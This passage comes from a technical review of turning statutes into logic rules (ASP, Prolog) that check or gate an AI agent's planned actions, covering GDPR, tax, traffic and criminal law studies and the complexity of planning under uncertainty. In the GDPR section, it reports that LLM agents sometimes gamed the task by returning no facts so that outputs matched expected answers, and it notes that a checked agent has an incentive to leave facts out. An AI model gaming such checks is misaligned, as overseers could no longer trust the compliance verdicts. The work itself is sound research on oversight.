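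Neither version can trace how a fact came to be true, the way xclingo does for the taxi. A user whose request fails can learn which duty or act caused the violation, but not which of the 1,543 lines led to it. Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider such a trace essential for explaining decisions, but difficult to add because some conclusions rest on the absence of facts. They also find the language unsuitable for legal experts who can't program, so the person best placed to judge an interpretation may be unable to read its code.

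## Translating statutes into rules, and where the text resists

For every program so far, a person has had to turn the rules into code. The work is slow. Anecdotally, a proficient coder gets through four or five pages of legal text a day. Language models are much faster, but somebody still has to check their output.

### AI agents encode the GDPR

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had language models encode articles of the GDPR and then had people review the results. The process has four steps:

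1. A drafting agent takes an article and writes a scenario of 200 to 300 words that ends in a yes-or-no question. It also writes a rule that captures the article and a list of facts from the scenario.
2. An ordinary program applies the rule to the facts and returns true or false.
3. Four other agents each give a score from 0 to 100. One judges the scenario, one the format of the rule, one the logic and one the law.
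4. If the average is below the threshold of 70, the drafting agent tries again with their feedback.

The rules consist of conditions and exceptions, and any fact that nobody supplies counts as not established, so they convert easily into ASP. Article 20, for example, gives people the right to receive their personal data in a machine-readable form and take it to another company:

```
portability :- requested, own_personal_data, automated,
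               consent_or_contract, not harms_others.
```

Four hundred samples passed this process. Six reviewers with experience in AI and legal reasoning picked 120 of the clearest and sorted them into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed the sorting.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many cases were good, so the study gives no error rate. No two reviewers looked at the same case, so it also can't show how often they would have agreed. The study is useful for the errors it describes, which got past four automated verifiers. The scoring lets such errors through too easily, because a sample that scored 0 on the law and 95 on everything else would average 71 and pass.

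### What the reviewers found

The agents did well when an article listed definite conditions. In one case, a customer called Sofia asks a fitness app to send her data to a competitor, and the app offers only screenshots or PDFs. The rule above correctly derives that Sofia has the right to her data, whatever the app does.

The bad cases include these:

| Article | Situation | Error | Likely result |
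|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (health data) | An employer wants medical details from its staff health provider | The provider's exception also covers the employer | Wrong approval |
| 6 (lawful grounds) | An online pharmacy wants to send marketing emails | Facts about filling the order also justify the emails | Wrong approval |
| 7 (consent) | A company plans to pre-tick its advertising box | The facts describe the present form, not the planned one | Wrong approval |
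| 20 (portability) | A company has not yet verified a customer's identity | The right depends on verification | Right wrongly denied |

In the Article 9 case, a steel company hires a health provider to examine its machine operators. The article allows health professionals to process medical data for this purpose. The company's HR department then asks for the operators' anxiety scores and medication. In simplified ASP, the agents' rule amounts to this:

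```
lawful(D) :- health_data(D), uses(C,D,P),
             health_professional(C), medical(P).
```

C is the organisation, D the data and P the purpose. As soon as the provider uses the data lawfully, `lawful(D)` is true for everybody, including HR. The repair is to keep the organisation and the purpose in the conclusion:

```
lawful(C,D,P) :- health_data(D), uses(C,D,P),
                 health_professional(C), medical(P).
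```

HR now needs its own justification and has none. Each rule runs and is internally consistent, so running a solver won't show which one matches the article.

The Article 7 error matters most for checking plans. The question was whether a planned change to a consent form would be lawful, but most of the facts described the form before the change. Checking a plan requires facts about the state it will produce. The invoice program computed that state from the effects of each action, but an agent that extracts facts from a description has to work out which version the question is about.

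In the Article 20 case, the company should verify who is asking before it releases any data, but the customer has the right even before that check. The agents made verification a condition of the right, so an unverified customer had no right. The GDPR program's `pending` verdict would fit this situation better.

Some rules gave the right answer but were fragile. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. The agents required eight separate facts, such as `no_vital_interests_basis`, to establish that no exception applied, instead of using default negation. As with `risk_likely` in the GDPR program, one missing fact could therefore remove a prohibition.

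Nguyen and colleagues found that the faulty rules tended to permit too much, which is a worse error for a gate than forbidding too much. The agents also sometimes gamed the task. The agent extracting facts could return none so that the result matched the expected answer. An agent whose plan is being checked would have the same incentive to leave out facts, so it should not supply them.

### Traffic, tax and theft

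Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, ran a narrower test on twenty rules that German courts have derived from one road marking, the solid white line. Their prompt has GPT-4.1 work in four stages. The model identifies who does what under which conditions, describes the scene, turns the description into Prolog and prints the result in a standard format. The scene description states facts that the rule leaves implicit, for example that the line separates two directions of traffic.

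The four-stage prompt produced correct code for 15 of the 20 rules, compared with 12 for a prompt with nineteen worked examples in ordinary English and 11 for one with examples in a restricted form of English. It corrected four of the ordinary-English prompt's errors but introduced one new error, which is weak evidence that the method is better. All three prompts produced incorrect code for a rule that a driver must not start overtaking in a lane too narrow to do so without crossing the line. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best current models, which would probably avoid some of these errors.

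Tax law allows a larger test. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, compared two uses of a model on a set of US tax questions. In one, the model reads the statute and answers directly. In the other, it translates only the facts of the case into Prolog, and a solver applies rules that people encoded by hand. Since models may have memorised these questions, the researchers also changed the numbers in the statute and the cases. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no questions answered correctly:

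| Model | Method | Original numbers | Changed numbers | No calculation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 98 | 73 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | Translation | 95 | 95 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Direct answer | 99 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Translation | 98 | 98 | 80 |

When the numbers changed, direct answers became much less accurate, but translation did not. Memorisation is one likely reason, because Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out the original wording of a question from reworded copies. The false statements in the new questions may also have been harder to reject, because their amounts were within about 5% of the correct one.

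The last column covers conceptual questions, such as whether somebody is a dependent. Translation scored about ten points lower on these. A solver helps with arithmetic and combining conditions, but it can't correct a fact the model has described badly.

This comparison did not require the models to translate the statute. In earlier results by Jurayj and colleagues, which Kordjamshidi and colleagues reprint, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 gave many more wrong answers when they had to translate it. When GPT-5 also wrote the statute's rules, it got 53% of tax calculations right and 13% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest because the code failed its checks. With hand-written rules, it got 50% right and 2% wrong. For GPT-4.1, using hand-written rules reduced the share of wrong answers from 31% to 1%.

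*XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) presents a hand-written ASP encoding of articles of the Italian Criminal Code, including those on theft, robbery and personal injury. The researchers had good reason not to leave this to a language model. Whether taking something from a person is snatch theft or robbery can depend on how tightly the object was attached to the victim's body. When they asked ChatGPT to encode this, it wrote two rules that together made any attached object count as tightly attached, which removed the distinction.

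They consulted legal experts on the wording instead and adjusted the rules until the program reproduced known judgments. They give no accuracy figure for judgments the program had not seen, so it is hard to say how much better the hand-written version is.

### When people encode the same provision

People also disagree about how to encode a law. In a 2020 Australian experiment, three legally trained research assistants separately encoded four sections of the Copyright Act on fair dealing, which allows uses such as copying for research or study. On average, two coders shared about 4% of their terms and none of their rules. They then spent two hours agreeing on key terms before encoding three other sections. This time they shared 58% of their terms but only 1% of their rules. Tidying names and syntax afterwards raised the share of matching rules to 17% for the first task and 39% for the second.

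The coders disagreed less than these figures suggest, because two rules can look different and have the same effect. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. But some differences were substantive. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, whereas an Australian court has considered research and study separately. Another provision lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, and one of the three coders encoded these without an obligation.

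*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) looked at whether encodings give correct advice. Fifteen teams, mostly of students, had up to five hours to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an advice tool. The excerpt, from section 523(a), lists debts that survive bankruptcy: debts for fraud, family support such as alimony, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

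Courts agree that each type of debt needs to be considered separately, but only two of the fifteen tools did this. Several teams thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling as a student. Other tools showed no further questions once a user mentioned child support, so the user never learned about relief from student loans.

Adding a law student made little difference. One of the six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one of the nine teams of computer scientists. The law students generally understood the provision, but their outlines left gaps that their partners had to fill by guessing. Even so, 15 of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the six law students, would have let court clerks use their tool to decide cases.

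Experienced teams with more time would presumably do better, but they would still have to interpret the text. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers used to treat encoding as a largely literal translation and are now turning to methods that make the interpretation explicit.

### Why the text resists

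Some of these errors come from carelessness or a weak model, but any encoder could easily make the others, because the provision doesn't contain everything a program needs.

The most familiar obstacle to translation is open texture, meaning vague words that take judgement to apply. One of the German rules lets a driver overtake beside a solid line if they keep "a sufficient distance" from other road users. Zin and colleagues found that the model turned such phrases into predicates like `safe_distance` without attaching a number. This is faithful to the text, but the program cannot apply the rule until somebody specifies whether the distance is sufficient.

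Discretion can leave an official with a choice even when every fact is clear. Under Article 347 of the Chinese Criminal Law, selling a small quantity of drugs without aggravating circumstances carries up to three years in prison. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, built a system in which one model argues for the prosecution and another for the defence, while a solver checks which provisions apply. For a man who had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets, the system proposed two years, while the actual sentence was fourteen months. Both are within the range, and the article gives no formula for choosing between them.

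Cross-references require the person encoding a statute to consult other provisions. Section 523(a) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, for example, applies to discharges under six other provisions. Its terms may also have different meanings in other statutes. One participant who searched for "dependents" ended up reading tax law, and two teams took their definition of "undue hardship" from disability law, where it concerns employers.

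A provision can also mention exceptions without stating them. Under another of the German rules, a driver may cross a solid line "only in exceptional cases". An encoder can write `not exceptional(T)`, but the provision doesn't define which cases are exceptional. Without further rules or facts, the program forbids every crossing. Adding a list of exceptions still leaves it forbidding any case not on the list, such as swerving around a fallen tree.

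An encoder who reads only one law, such as the traffic code, can easily miss its conflicts with others. German criminal procedure, for example, allows private citizens to detain offenders in some circumstances, which might seem to justify driving across the line to catch one. A court held that it does not, at least when the driver only wants to identify somebody whose offence did no harm.

The usual principles for resolving conflicts can themselves conflict. Dovier and colleagues found a 2022 ruling in which a court in Bari held that neck pain is not an illness. This matters because the crime of personal injury requires an illness. Italy's highest criminal court had held in 2008 that neck pain is an illness. The later ruling prevails under one principle and the higher court's ruling under another. The program derives a `contradiction` atom instead of choosing between them.

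Finally, some facts are not settled until a later proceeding. Section 523(a)(4) covers debts for fraud, but a debtor may deny the fraud until a court rules on it. An Italian criminal case can go through three levels of court, and new evidence on appeal can change the facts. Dovier and colleagues' program can then be run again with the new facts, but a gate must allow or block an action before the agent takes it.

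### What to do with a vague term

Suppose that a self-driving car plans to overtake another car, and that lawyers could defend reading "sufficient distance" as 1 metre, 1.5 metres or 2 metres. An encoder can keep all three readings with a choice rule, as with the open risk assessment in the GDPR program. The distances here are in centimetres:

```
1 { reading(100); reading(150); reading(200) } 1.
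violated(distance,T) :- occ(overtake,T), gap(G,T),
                        reading(R), G < R.
```

The numbers outside the braces require exactly one reading, so there are three answer sets. A gate can approve the plan if none of them contains a violation, refuse it if all of them do, and otherwise refer it to a person. The simpler alternative is to encode only the strictest reading. The table compares the two for four gaps:

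| Gap | Readings violated | Three readings | Strictest reading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | All | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1.2 m | 1.5 m and 2 m | Refer | Refuse |
| 1.7 m | 2 m | Refer | Refuse |
| 2.2 m | None | Approve | Approve |

If a court would accept 1 metre, the strictest reading wrongly refuses two of the four plans. Keeping three readings leads to two referrals, which nobody can answer while the car is waiting to pull out. Neither method approves an unlawful plan, as long as no court would require more than 2 metres.

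Dovier and colleagues use a choice rule like this to represent how tightly a stolen object was attached. If new evidence emerges, such as a photograph showing space between a handbag and the victim's waist, a hard constraint can eliminate the answer sets it contradicts. They suggest that a judge can reasonably accept a conclusion that holds in every answer set, while one that holds in only a few needs more analysis.

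An encoder should also check whether more than one reading is available in a given case. US courts use two tests for undue hardship, but which one applies depends mainly on which court hears the case. A program that kept both tests everywhere would refer cases even when the debtor's address could show which test applies.

An encoding can be much stricter than the law it translates. Five of the six mixed teams in Escher and colleagues' experiment made the undue hardship test more rigid than judges do, often by replacing a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line. Courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above that line, and judges have said that a minimal standard leaves room for small pleasures such as keeping a pet. These tools would have wrongly classified some debtors as having no case.

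Being strict is also unsafe when refusal can break a rule. A company that demands more proof of identity before releasing personal data is less likely to give it to an impostor, but more likely to turn away someone with a right to it under Article 20, which also violates the GDPR. No level of proof is the cautious choice under both provisions, so the encoder has to find out what each one requires.

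When GPT-5 answered the tax questions directly, it got 76% of the calculations right and 24% wrong. Translating the facts for the hand-written rules cut the wrong answers to 2%, but the right ones also fell to 50%, so almost half of the cases had to be referred to a person. That is worthwhile if a mistake is expensive and an accountant is available, but it could mean dozens of interruptions for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls in one task.

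What triggers a referral also matters. In that experiment the trigger was code that failed its checks, and Chen and colleagues let human lawyers step in after three failed attempts to resolve a contradiction. The Article 9 rule that let HR read medical data would have passed both tests, since it runs and is consistent. Marking vague predicates and referring any plan whose verdict depends on one catches more errors, but still misses those in parts that the encoder thinks are clear. One of the mixed teams sensibly sent users to a lawyer about undue hardship, but its tool still got the structure of the three debts wrong.

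The remaining option is to leave the judgement as a fact for a person or a model to supply, as the GDPR program did with `risk_unlikely`. If a model supplies it, the check is only as reliable as the model's judgement. In the pharmacy case, a customer had left the box for marketing emails unticked, but the drafting agent recorded that her rights did not outweigh the pharmacy's interest in sending them, and the verifying agents accepted this. The solver would then wrongly approve the emails, even though its reasoning from the recorded facts was correct. A person might judge better but would take longer, and another person might disagree.

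An encoder can combine these options. A model could supply the judgement in routine cases, and a person could decide when the defensible readings lead to different verdicts. If nobody can answer in time, the system could fall back on the strictest reading, but only where refusing the action breaks no duty.

### A passed check and a lawful act

Even when a rule is encoded correctly, its result may establish less than the user thinks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a positive result does not necessarily mean compliance. In Sofia's case, the rule returns "true" because she has the right to her data, although the app violates that right by offering only PDFs. A gate that treated "true" as approval would let the violation continue.

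An encoding also covers only the provisions someone put into it. Under one of the German rules, crossing a solid line does not violate the prohibition on overtaking in section 5 of the traffic code. A plan to cross the line could therefore pass a check of section 5 and still break the rule about the line. All three prompts that Zin and colleagues used produced a wrong translation of the rule about section 5.

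An encoding is one reading of the law, and a judge may reject it. In Australia, only a court can settle what a statute means, and only when deciding an actual dispute, so a company can't have its code approved in advance.

Even a government can encode its own law incorrectly, and its decision to use the encoding does not make the results lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically calculated debts that welfare recipients supposedly owed. Its errors led to hundreds of thousands of wrongful demands and a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

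A legislature could give an encoding legal authority by enacting it along with the text, but it would then have to decide which version prevails when the two differ. More modestly, it could provide by statute that anyone who follows an official encoding counts as complying. A regulator could also publish an encoding and promise not to penalise people who rely on it, but this might not protect them if somebody else sued.

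It helps to record where each rule comes from. Dovier and colleagues add a `using_judgment` atom when a conclusion depends on a rule learned from earlier judgments, because in Italy such judgments can guide a court but are not part of the legal code. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability by design* that turning a text into rules implicitly includes explaining them. If the person encoding the rules writes this explanation down, a lawyer can dispute the interpretation without reading the program.

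A company has more freedom with its own office rulebook. Within the law, it can declare that the code is the rule and the English version is only a summary. If the code then allows a payment that the managers meant to forbid, an assistant that makes the payment hasn't broken any rule.

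## Looking several steps ahead when outcomes are uncertain

Every action in the invoice and GDPR plans had a known effect, so each plan had one outcome. Many real actions are less predictable. A payment can fail, a customer may not reply, and a file may turn out to contain medical records. Looking ahead then means checking several possible futures, and their number grows with every step.

In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) study agents that have learned to earn rewards and must then obey a norm that nobody considered during training. Retraining takes time, so in the meantime an ASP program plans the agent's next few moves so that, if possible, nothing the environment does can lead to a violation.

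### The gardener and the frogs

Their running example is a game called Gardener. An agent crosses a grid with walls to reach a target cell, moving one cell north, south, east or west at a time. Some cells contain plants and others frogs, and the agent kills whatever is in a cell it enters. Frogs move one cell in any direction at each step. Training rewarded the agent only for arriving quickly, so it tramples anything on its route. The new norm forbids killing.

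At each step the program plans the next k moves, where k is the horizon. For each possible plan, it finds the worst outcome the frogs' movements could cause, and it picks the plan whose worst outcome has the lowest penalty. If several plans tie, it chooses the one closest to what the agent would have done anyway, using the scores that training produced for every action in every state. The agent usually makes one move before the program plans again. With k = 1, this amounts to the supervisor that filtered Pac-Man's moves.

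Adam and Eiter call a plan strict if its worst case contains no violation. A strict plan may not exist, or it may keep the agent away from the target, so they also define a version that weighs penalties against expected reward.

### "Can it comply?" and "can nothing make it violate?"

Suppose the agent is in a corridor and a frog is two cells to the east. If the agent moves east, the frog may hop away, or it may hop west into the same cell and die. The agent can't be sure which will happen, so a gate that guarantees compliance has to rule out the possibility that the frog dies.

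The obvious ASP program establishes only the first. It guesses the agent's moves and the frog's moves, and a hard constraint discards every run in which the frog dies. But because the solver chooses the frog's moves too, it returns a plan in which the agent goes east and the frog moves out of the way.

Adam and Eiter therefore divide the program into a part that guesses the agent's moves and a part that checks them against everything the frogs could do. The check uses a technique called saturation. In simplified form:

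```
step(1..k).
dir(north; south; west; east).

% Guess the agent's moves and the frog's moves.
agent(north,T) | agent(south,T) | agent(west,T) | agent(east,T) :- step(T).
frog(north,T) | frog(south,T) | frog(west,T) | frog(east,T) :- step(T).

% Agent and frog have been in different cells up to step T.
ok(0).
ok(T) :- apart(T), ok(T-1).

% If all k steps are safe, add every frog move.
sat :- ok(k).
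frog(D,T) :- sat, dir(D), step(T).
:- not sat.
```

The vertical bar means "or". If the plan is safe for one sequence of frog moves, the program derives `sat` and then adds all the other frog moves as well, even though a frog can't go north and south at once. This works because an answer set may not contain a smaller set that satisfies the same rules. If some sequence of frog moves leads to a death, that sequence forms such a smaller set, without `sat`. The large set is then no longer an answer set, and the last line discards the small one. A plan survives only if no sequence of frog moves leads to a death. (Another rule derives `sat` when a frog walks into a wall, so that impossible moves don't count against the plan.)

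The large set mixes all the futures, so the program can't simply count the deaths in it. To allow for penalties, Adam and Eiter let the program mark a step as "bad", which exempts that step from the check. The solver then minimises the number of marked steps.

The guarantee is stricter than it needs to be because it covers a fixed list of moves, as though the agent could not observe anything after the first one. An agent that sees the frog hop west could step aside, so a strict check may reject a move that the agent could have followed up safely.

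### What looking further ahead achieved

The table gives averages for Gardener on grids of 100 by 100 cells and for the largest Pac-Man maze, where the norm was not to eat ghosts. To save time, the program considered only a window of cells around the agent:

| Game | Window radius | Horizon | Killed or eaten | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants only | Trained agent alone | – | 11.2 | – |
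| | 5 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.27 s |
| | 5 | 6 | 2.7 | 0.41 s |
| Plants and frogs | Trained agent alone | – | 6.8 | 0.05 s |
| | 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.28 s |
| | 3 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.47 s |
| | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.4 s |
| | 5 | 6 | 1.7 | 6.5 s |
| Pac-Man | Trained agent alone | – | 2.28 | – |
| | 5 | 1 | 0.09 | Under 0.06 s |
| | 5 | 6 | 0.03 | Under 0.06 s |

Looking one step ahead prevented about half the deaths in Gardener and 96% of those in Pac-Man. Looking further ahead helped most in Gardener, where an agent can walk into a passage that leads only through plants. It also raised the share of Pac-Man games won from 78% to 88%.

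The planning horizon has to match the size of the window. With plants only and a radius of three, planning six steps ahead saved no more plants than planning four, presumably because the last moves took the agent outside the window. With frogs, the wider window made each step more than four times slower without saving anything more, and grounding took 55 seconds before the first move.

All these tests used the version that weighs norms against reward so that the agent never got stuck. They do not show how often a strict plan existed. Some of the remaining deaths may have been unavoidable on the way to the target.

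A third experiment used a network router that can store eighteen items. The router should not keep news for more than ten time steps or discard government content less than twenty steps old. Planning three steps ahead eliminated violations of the norm on government content in four of five scenarios, but in the other they fell only from 95 to 88. Adam and Eiter explain that requests for government content filled the store, after which every choice broke a rule. The router also could not foresee the shortage of space by planning only three steps ahead.

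### What each kind of check costs

Checking a single plan whose effects are known takes the least computation. *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen) gives an upper bound on the time proportional to n × o × T, where n is the number of steps, o the number of obligations and T the time it takes to test one condition. A plan with ten steps and 200 obligations needs about 2,000 rounds of such tests. The bound assumes that the process has no loops and that each obligation has a trigger, a condition and a deadline.

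Finding a compliant plan is much harder, even when nothing is uncertain. The same paper proves that deciding whether a business process has at least one compliant execution is NP-complete. Deciding whether all its executions comply is coNP-complete, which is equally hard in practice. The first proof uses tasks that a company can do in any order and rules of the form "do not do task B right after task A". Finding an order that breaks none of these rules is the same problem as finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Twenty tasks have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, whereas checking one order means looking at nineteen adjacent pairs.

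These are worst cases. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues observe in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that real process models are usually simple enough to check by brute force. That may not be true for an AI agent, because it makes up its procedure as it goes instead of following a few branches that somebody designed.

When outcomes are uncertain, the solver has to find a plan and then show that it works however the environment responds. This second task is itself a hard search. For plans of polynomial length (at most a fixed power of the problem's size), the combined problem is complete for a class called Σ2P, which contains NP and is probably larger. Saturation lets ASP express problems in this class.

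Without a limit on length the costs rise again. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, puts the results in order. They concern reaching a goal with certainty, but a norm fits in if the goal includes "no violation so far":

| Task | Assumptions | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Check one plan | Known effects | Polynomial time |
| Check one fixed plan | Uncertain effects | coNP |
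| Find a plan of polynomial length | Known effects | NP-complete |
| Find a plan of polynomial length | Uncertain effects, no observations | Σ2P-complete |
| Find a plan of any length | Known effects | PSPACE-complete |
| Find a plan of any length | Uncertain effects, no observations | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Find a branching plan | Uncertain effects, agent sees everything | EXP-complete |
| Find a branching plan | Uncertain effects, agent sees part | 2-EXP-complete |

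PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount, and EXPSPACE to an exponential amount. EXP limits time to an exponential amount, and 2-EXP to an exponential of an exponential. The jump in difficulty comes from not knowing the current state. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, but an agent that can't see which one it is in has to track the set of states it might be in, and there are about 10^308 such sets. Planning is easiest for an agent that sees everything after each step, harder for one that sees nothing, and hardest for one that sees only part, as tool-using agents do.

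For a gate, the first two rows matter most, because the agent has already proposed the plan. A fixed ten-step plan has 59,049 possible runs if each call can return one of three results. A computer can check that many, but each additional step triples the number.

Published speed tests mostly concern the first row. *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms* (Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues, 2023) tested seven reasoners on artificial cases, using eight norms about a software-style evaluation licence. With 50 cases, clingo took 0.05 seconds, PROLEG (a legal extension of Prolog) took 1.4 seconds, and the argumentation tool Arg2P took 32 minutes. When the rules were copied 200 times, clingo scaled best, while PROLEG needed more than 15 seconds for ten cases.

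PROLEG and Arg2P were the only reasoners in the comparison that explained their conclusions, and Robaldo and colleagues think this is why they were slow. The comparison left out deadlines and planning, so it doesn't show how well the reasoners would handle frogs. AOPL-P's times of several seconds, by contrast, were for searching for a route.

### Twenty tools and ten steps

If an office assistant has 20 tools, such as email, payments and file search, and each tool has 50 possible argument settings, it can make 1,000 different calls and 10^30 sequences of ten calls. A program that tested a billion sequences a second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. Solvers are faster because they rule out many sequences at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in search time as sequences get longer, in the worst case. Checking a single proposed sequence is much easier, since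 it only requires going through its ten steps.

The figure of 50 settings is too low, because the body of an email is free text. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^400 possible versions. Grounding needs a finite list, so another component has to sort messages into categories such as "contains personal data" before the solver sees them. A wrong label leads to a wrong verdict, and even a correct one can miss some of a message's effects. For example, an assistant forbidden to pay invoice b could email a colleague in accounts and ask them to pay it.

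The results of a file search are harder to plan for than a frog's moves, because a frog has only four possible moves and a search can return almost anything. Suppose the assistant plans to open a file and email its contents to a supplier. If the file contains medical records, the email breaks the GDPR. Checking the plan against every possible result would mean rejecting it, along with nearly every other plan that sends the contents of an unopened file.

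The invoice program listed invoices a and b in advance, but an assistant can also create invoice c halfway through a plan, along with files, accounts and calendar entries. *Planning with Object Creation* (Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding a plan when actions can create objects is only semi-decidable, which means a search will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. The problem becomes decidable if there is a limit on how many objects exist at any one time. Corrêa's *Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* proves that forbidding deletion doesn't make the problem decidable.

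An encoder can reserve names such as `new1` to `new20`, but adding them to a hundred existing objects raises the number of ground copies of a three-variable rule from a million to about 1.7 million. Checking a given plan is easier here too, because the plan's length limits how many names are needed. If each call creates at most one object, a ten-step plan needs at most ten new names.

Finally, an AI agent rarely carries out the plan it announced, because it reads each result before deciding what to do next. Checking this behavior requires a branching plan that gives the next action for every possible result. If each of the 1,000 calls can return one of three results, a ten-step branching plan contains 29,524 decisions, and there are about 10^88,572 such plans, too many to search exhaustively. The agent also usually has no branching plan to submit for checking.

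An agent's tools may change during a run. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) models agent harnesses, the software that offers a language model tools, passes on its calls and enforces policies. It represents tools and policies as modules, and treats loading or unloading a module as an action like any other. The rules in force before a step determine whether the step can happen. A company could therefore include a rule against unloading the payment policy, and that rule would still apply to a step that would unload the policy.

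In theory, this flexibility adds little computational complexity. Ji proves that checking a proposed step takes polynomial time, deciding whether an action has any possible next state is NP-complete, and deciding whether the agent can ever reach a goal is PSPACE-complete, as in ordinary planning. The results assume a finite list of objects and modules, so they don't cover tools the agent writes for itself or an unlimited number of new files.

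### Typed effects and short horizons

One remedy is to describe calls by their effects instead of their exact arguments. The solver doesn't need the wording of an email if it knows that the email goes outside the company and contains personal data. Suppose that the 1,000 calls reduce to twelve types of effect:

| Calls the solver distinguishes | Sequences of ten | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|
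| 1,000 exact calls | 10^30 | 1 billion |
| 12 types of effect | 62 billion | 1,728 |

With three possible results per call, the bottom right cell grows to 46,656 combinations, which a solver can handle easily.

The types have to preserve every detail the norms refer to. For example, a rule might require a second signature for paying a supplier more than €10,000 in a month. If the encoder's types are "payment up to €10,000" and "payment over €10,000", an assistant can make two payments of €6,000 in a month and pass the check without a second signature, so the state also needs to include the running total. When the encoder isn't sure what a call does, its type should include every effect the call might have. This is cautious but leads to more refusals, just as the strictest reading of a vague term does. It also doesn't catch the email to accounts unless asking somebody to pay is a separate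 type.

How far ahead an agent needs to look depends on the norms. In Pac-Man, eating a ghost immediately breaks the norm against eating ghosts, so looking one step ahead prevented almost all violations. Looking three steps ahead would not help with a duty due in thirty days, because none of those steps will break it.

### Rechecking and replanning

If the gate checks again after every result, unknown results become much less of a problem. It can let the assistant open the file and postpone its decision on the email until a person or program has classified the contents as medical records or not. The gate then has only one possibility to consider. This works whenever the agent can get the missing information before it does something irreversible.

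Rechecking takes time, but some steps may not need it. When Adam and Eiter let the agent make two moves before planning again, the average time per step roughly halved and the number of deaths hardly changed. An office assistant could similarly skip the check between two file searches, but probably not between two payments.

*Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built around replanning. The system doesn't use ASP, but its treatment of norms suits a gate. In its example, a company sends a user's personal data from the user's server to a processing server, computes job recommendations and sends them back. There are two datasets, two processing methods and, for each journey, two possible intermediate servers (node 1 in the EU and node 2 outside it), which makes sixteen plans.

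Legal norms are hard constraints. The legal checker rejects eight plans because they use a dataset that the user has not released for recommendations. Ethical norms are soft and only rank the eight plans that remain. The six ethical norms include keeping data inside the EU, avoiding busy servers and avoiding biased processing. Each norm produces its own ranking, and the plan that wins the most pairwise comparisons comes first. That plan sends the data through node 1 both ways.

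In the example, node 1 fails after the processing, when three of the plan's five steps are done. The planner records the facts that each later step depends on, so it detects that the plan no longer works. It makes a new plan that returns the recommendations through node 2, and both checkers examine it. The transfer is legal because the user has consented to it. In effect, the company has carried out a plan that originally tied for second place.

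In this system, no ethical advantage can make up for an illegal step, whereas Adam and Eiter's experiments gave every violation a penalty that could be outweighed. This system is therefore the better model for a gate, but its foresight is weaker because it accounts for the failure of node 1 only after it happens. If the user had consented only to transfers within the EU, the first three steps would still have passed, since the legal checker judges each action separately. There would then have been no legal way to return the recommendations until node 1 recovered. A worst-case check that modelled server failures would have found this problem before the first transfer.

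Hayashi and colleagues give no running times and leave the complexity of their method to future work. The planner proposes plans in order of increasing cost, without checking whether they are legal, and half of its plans here were illegal. The researchers suggest building some of the norms into the planner so that it proposes fewer illegal plans.

### A permitted step with no lawful continuation

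Replanning fails completely if an earlier step has removed every compliant option. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase their data. The company has two rules: it must confirm the customer's identity before erasing anything, and it must erase the data by step 4. Customers confirm their identity by logging in, which requires an open account. An assistant can verify, close the account, erase the data or wait:

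```
action(verify; close; erase; wait).
{ occ(A,T) : action(A) } = 1 :- T = 0..3.

holds(open,0).
holds(open,T+1)     :- holds(open,T), not occ(close,T), T < 4.
holds(verified,T+1) :- occ(verify,T), holds(open,T).
holds(verified,T+1) :- holds(verified,T), T < 4.
holds(erased,T+1)   :- occ(erase,T).
holds(erased,T+1)   :- holds(erased,T), T < 4.

violated(identity,T) :- occ(erase,T), not holds(verified,T).
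violated(deadline,4) :- not holds(erased,4).
:- violated(C,T).
```

Of the 256 possible sequences of four actions, 45 comply. They are distributed very unevenly over the first action:

| First action | Breaks a rule immediately | Compliant continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | No | 37 of 64 |
| Wait | No | 8 of 64 |
| Close the account | No | 0 of 64 |
| Erase | Yes | 0 of 64 |

Closing the account prevents the assistant from verifying the customer afterwards, even though it sounds like a natural response to the request and no rule forbids it. The assistant must then break either the first rule by erasing the data or the second by keeping it. A gate that checks one action at a time would approve the closure and every wait after it, and find a violation only at the deadline.

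Such traps need a duty. If a rulebook only prohibits actions, an agent can always comply by stopping.

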